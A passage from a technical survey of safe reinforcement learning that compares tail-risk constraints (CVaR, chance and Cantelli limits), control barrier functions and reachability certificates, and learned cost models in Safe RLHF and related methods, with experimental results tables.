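| Cost exceeded in at most 5% of runs | 1 | 0 | 6.56 |
| CVaR | 1 | 20 | 7.96 |
| CVaR from the normal formula | 1 | 21.5 | 5.61 |
| Cantelli | 1 | 44.4 | 10.5 |

The normal-distribution formula understates the machine's CVaR by almost a third. The Cantelli figure is too high, since it exceeds 9, the maximum cost of a run. Tail limits are much stricter than limits on the mean. Even when the machine runs slowly, the cost exceeds 1.4 in 17% of runs, so no policy for this machine meets a 5% chance constraint at that limit.

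*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* builds the constraint into an algorithm called Canary. The algorithm adds the cost so far, y, to the state, because a new cost c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc. It also limits the mean separately, because it uses the squared form of the constraint, which a policy with a mean far above the limit could also satisfy.

The main argument for Canary is that its estimates stay equally reliable as α shrinks, because it uses every episode with a cost above zero. If an operator collects 1,000 episodes and sets α to 0.02, an estimate of CVaR depends on only the worst 20. An estimate of the violation probability depends only on the episodes that exceed the limit. Canary loses this advantage when costs are rare, as with the policy that has a cost in only one episode out of 100.

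The experiments allowed 2% of episodes to exceed the limit and used 30 random seeds. The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR, and with CPO using a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit. All figures are from the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
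| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Point robot, goals | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Icy lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary was the safest method but earned the least reward of these three on every task. Its safety margin came largely from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. At α = 0.02, the Cantelli constraint requires the cost limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. On the ant task the limit was typically only 6.1 above, so the policies broke this constraint but still met the chance constraint easily. Canary's worst-case bound gives no assurance here because it is infinite when costs are not discounted, as in these experiments.

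The same results are evidence against TRC's assumption of a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the probability of exceeding the mean by 6.1 standard deviations is around one in a billion. The ant exceeded its limit about two million times as often.

### Randomness and model error in the same run

When the dynamics are uncertain, a run's cost varies for two reasons, and the law of total variance separates them:

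Var(G) = E[ Var(G | P) ] + Var( E[G | P] ).

The first term is the variance in cost due to randomness within a run, averaged over the plausible models P. The second is the variance of the cost value between models. For the machine with one of two equally likely parts, the first term is 4.47 and the second is 0.12, so model uncertainty accounts for less than 3% of the variance. But whether the policy meets its expected-cost limit depends on which part the machine has, because the policy meets the limit with only one of them.

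If the operator cares about the average of many runs, the model accounts for a larger share of the variance. Over 100 independent runs with the same unknown part, the variance due to randomness falls to 0.045 while the variance due to the model stays at 0.12, nearly three quarters of the total. The table shows what each type of limit allows for.

| Limit on | Randomness of a run | Error in the model |
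|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in the nominal model | No | No |
| Expected cost in the worst plausible model | No | Yes |
| CVaR or the Cantelli figure in the nominal model | Yes | No |
| CVaR or the Cantelli figure in the worst plausible model | Yes | Yes |

TRC and Canary estimate the tail from runs of the system they train on, so they need no learned model. If that system is a simulator, as it was for the wheeled robot, the simulator's errors still affect the estimate.

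### Staying out of unsafe states

Control theorists usually define safety without adding up costs. They choose a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and require every step to satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1−κ) h(s), with κ between 0 and 1.

A system that starts safe then stays safe, because h can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. Such an h is called a control barrier function. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and κ is 0.25, the robot may move up to 1 metre closer in one step when it is 4 metres away, but only 25 centimetres closer when it is 1 metre away.

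An action filter applies this rule to any policy. Before each action, it predicts the next state and makes the smallest change to the action needed to satisfy the inequality. This takes little computation if h is linear and the dynamics are control-affine, meaning that the next state is a straight-line function of the action.

Finding a suitable h can be hard because a state may be safe now but make a later unsafe state unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop in time. Reachability analysis is a way to find the states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. It replaces the sum of future costs with the worst future violation.

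Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, combined this idea with a learned model. Let v be the size of a violation, negative when there is room to spare. Their certificate Q follows the recursion

Q(s, a) = (1−γ) v(s, a) + γ max( v(s, a), Q(s′, a′) ),

and a state counts as safe if some action makes Q zero or negative. The discounting can hide a small violation. If the system has a margin of 1 now but will enter a state with a lasting violation of 0.05, then Q is −0.055 at γ = 0.9 and the present state counts as safe. At γ = 0.99, Q is positive.

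Because an ensemble of networks predicts the next state, Q is uncertain. Yu and colleagues fit a normal distribution to it and require the mean plus one or two standard deviations to be at most zero. If that sum is above zero, a separate policy trained only for safety takes over. On four simulated tasks, their algorithm had fewer violations during training than any of seven other methods. The guarantee assumes that the fitted distribution covers the true value. The simulator also picks a network at random for each step, so errors that persist throughout a run may partly cancel out, as with the variance recursions.

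*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier function with learned dynamics. It trains an ensemble of control-affine networks on a million logged transitions before the agent starts to learn, and assumes that the log covers the relevant states well. The filter shifts the predicted state by a margin, which is a multiple of the noise that the networks predict. That noise is averaged over the networks and does not include their disagreement, so the margin might not grow in unfamiliar states, where model error is most likely. The published formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. Under a speed limit, the margin should be added, because subtracting it makes an action look safer than it is.

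If no action satisfies the inequality, the filter allows a violation at a high penalty. On three robots with speed limits, CAPSULE had fewer violations than three expected-cost methods whose cost limits Narava and colleagues set to zero, but it did not eliminate violations. It also used a million more transitions than the other methods.

These approaches consider which outcomes are possible rather than the average cost, which is useful only if disturbances are bounded. The machine can fail at any step at either speed, so no policy can guarantee that it stays out of the failed state. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), expected-cost limits are vulnerable to rare, large costs and to a badly specified cost. Chance and CVaR limits need credible probabilities, and reachability methods need a justified uncertainty set.

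### What an expected cost can express

Expected cost is easier to work with than any of these alternatives, because linear programming and Lagrange multipliers both apply to it directly. It is also more flexible than the opening example suggests, because the designer chooses the cost. If the machine incurs a cost of 1 when it fails and nothing afterwards, the expected cost is the probability of failure, with later failures discounted. This is a tenth of the original expected cost, so the limit of 1.4 was equivalent to a limit of 0.14 on the discounted probability of failure.

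A chance constraint becomes an ordinary CMDP if the state includes the cost so far and the agent pays 1 when the total exceeds d. CVaR can be written as the minimum over η of

η + E[ max(G − η, 0) ] / α,

which for any fixed η is another expected cost. Even a ban on violations fits, since non-negative costs with a limit of zero allow no violation with positive probability. But then no policy has room to spare, so Slater's condition fails and the usual duality theorem no longer applies.

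The main difficulty is estimation, because an agent that incurs a cost only when an episode exceeds its limit gets no signal from most episodes. In the Canary experiments, CPO with this cost settled at a level where 3% to 6% of episodes exceeded the limit, instead of 2%. The critics are right that a limit on the average of an arbitrary cost can hide disasters, but they are wrong to claim that the CMDP framework cannot express anything else.

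### When the cost function is learned

All of this assumes that the designer can write down the cost, but nobody has a formula for how harmful a language model's reply is. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and a network learns to predict their preferences. A variant called Safe RLHF trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how the language model then maximises the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected learned cost, using an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

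This is a CMDP with one step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. There are no dynamics to learn, so model error cannot build up over time. If the learned cost of every reply is within ε of its true cost, the expected learned cost is also within ε of the expected true cost, but ε is difficult to establish.

The usual model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people judge reply y more harmful than reply y′ as

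1 / (1 + exp(c(y′) − c(y))).

A difference of 5 already gives a probability of 99.3%, so the comparisons give little information about whether the worse reply is slightly or vastly worse. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that cost models trained this way therefore miss rare, very large costs and underestimate the average, so an unsafe policy seems to meet its limit. They study control tasks, where one accident often leads to others. To correct the underestimate, they use labels for whole runs, safe or unsafe, and train the model to score unsafe runs above a positive threshold instead of just above zero. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier tail, but the proof does not show that the costs are right, because the designer chooses the threshold.

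*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tail of the learned cost directly. Its method, RAD, compares the cost distribution with the original model's at every quantile and can give the worst quantiles more weight. When RAD was used with CVaR weights on a small language model, the cost model classified 97% of replies as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. RAD's average learned cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its tail was lower.

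RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF was less clear when a different language model judged replies to a separate set of harmful prompts. With CVaR weights, RAD won 29% of comparisons and lost 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. With another weighting, it won 30% and lost 21%. Controlling the tail of a learned cost helps only to the extent that the cost model ranks the worst replies correctly.

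HC-RLHF adds a statistical test. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model under a cautious version of the cost limit, then measure its learned cost on prompts not used in training. They release the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average learned cost is within the limit. If the sample average is normally distributed and the prompts in use resemble those in the test, the probability that the method returns a model whose average learned cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, it never returned a model that was unsafe by this measure. The guarantee covers only sampling error and assumes that the cost model is correct.

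Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, bound the error in the learned function itself. Their constraint is a minimum level of welfare for a protected group, but the same reasoning applies to a maximum cost. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and reply. The comparisons then give a confidence region for the weights, and each policy gets a margin

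b(π) = β × ‖ average features under π ‖,

where β is the radius of the region and the norm is larger in directions that the comparisons cover poorly. For a cost, the operator would require the estimated average plus b(π) to be within the limit. The margin holds for all policies at once, so it also covers the policy that an optimiser picks because its estimated cost is low.

The radius shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and can be very large. With scores between −3 and 3, 100 features and a million comparisons, the basic formula gives a radius of about 4, before a constant factor. Latham and Moharrami also derive a sharper version. Developers usually build cost models as neural networks that learn their own features, and neither version automatically applies to these.

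Latham and Moharrami point out a further problem with any absolute limit. Adding the same amount to the cost of every reply to a prompt doesn't change any comparison between replies, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero is. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out but still uses a limit of zero in its main test, so passing the test does not establish that the replies are harmless on average. A limit relative to the original model's cost avoids the problem but is useful only if the original model is acceptably safe. Latham and Moharrami's guarantee, like HC-RLHF's, covers only an average over prompts, so one prompt in a hundred could still produce a very harmful reply.
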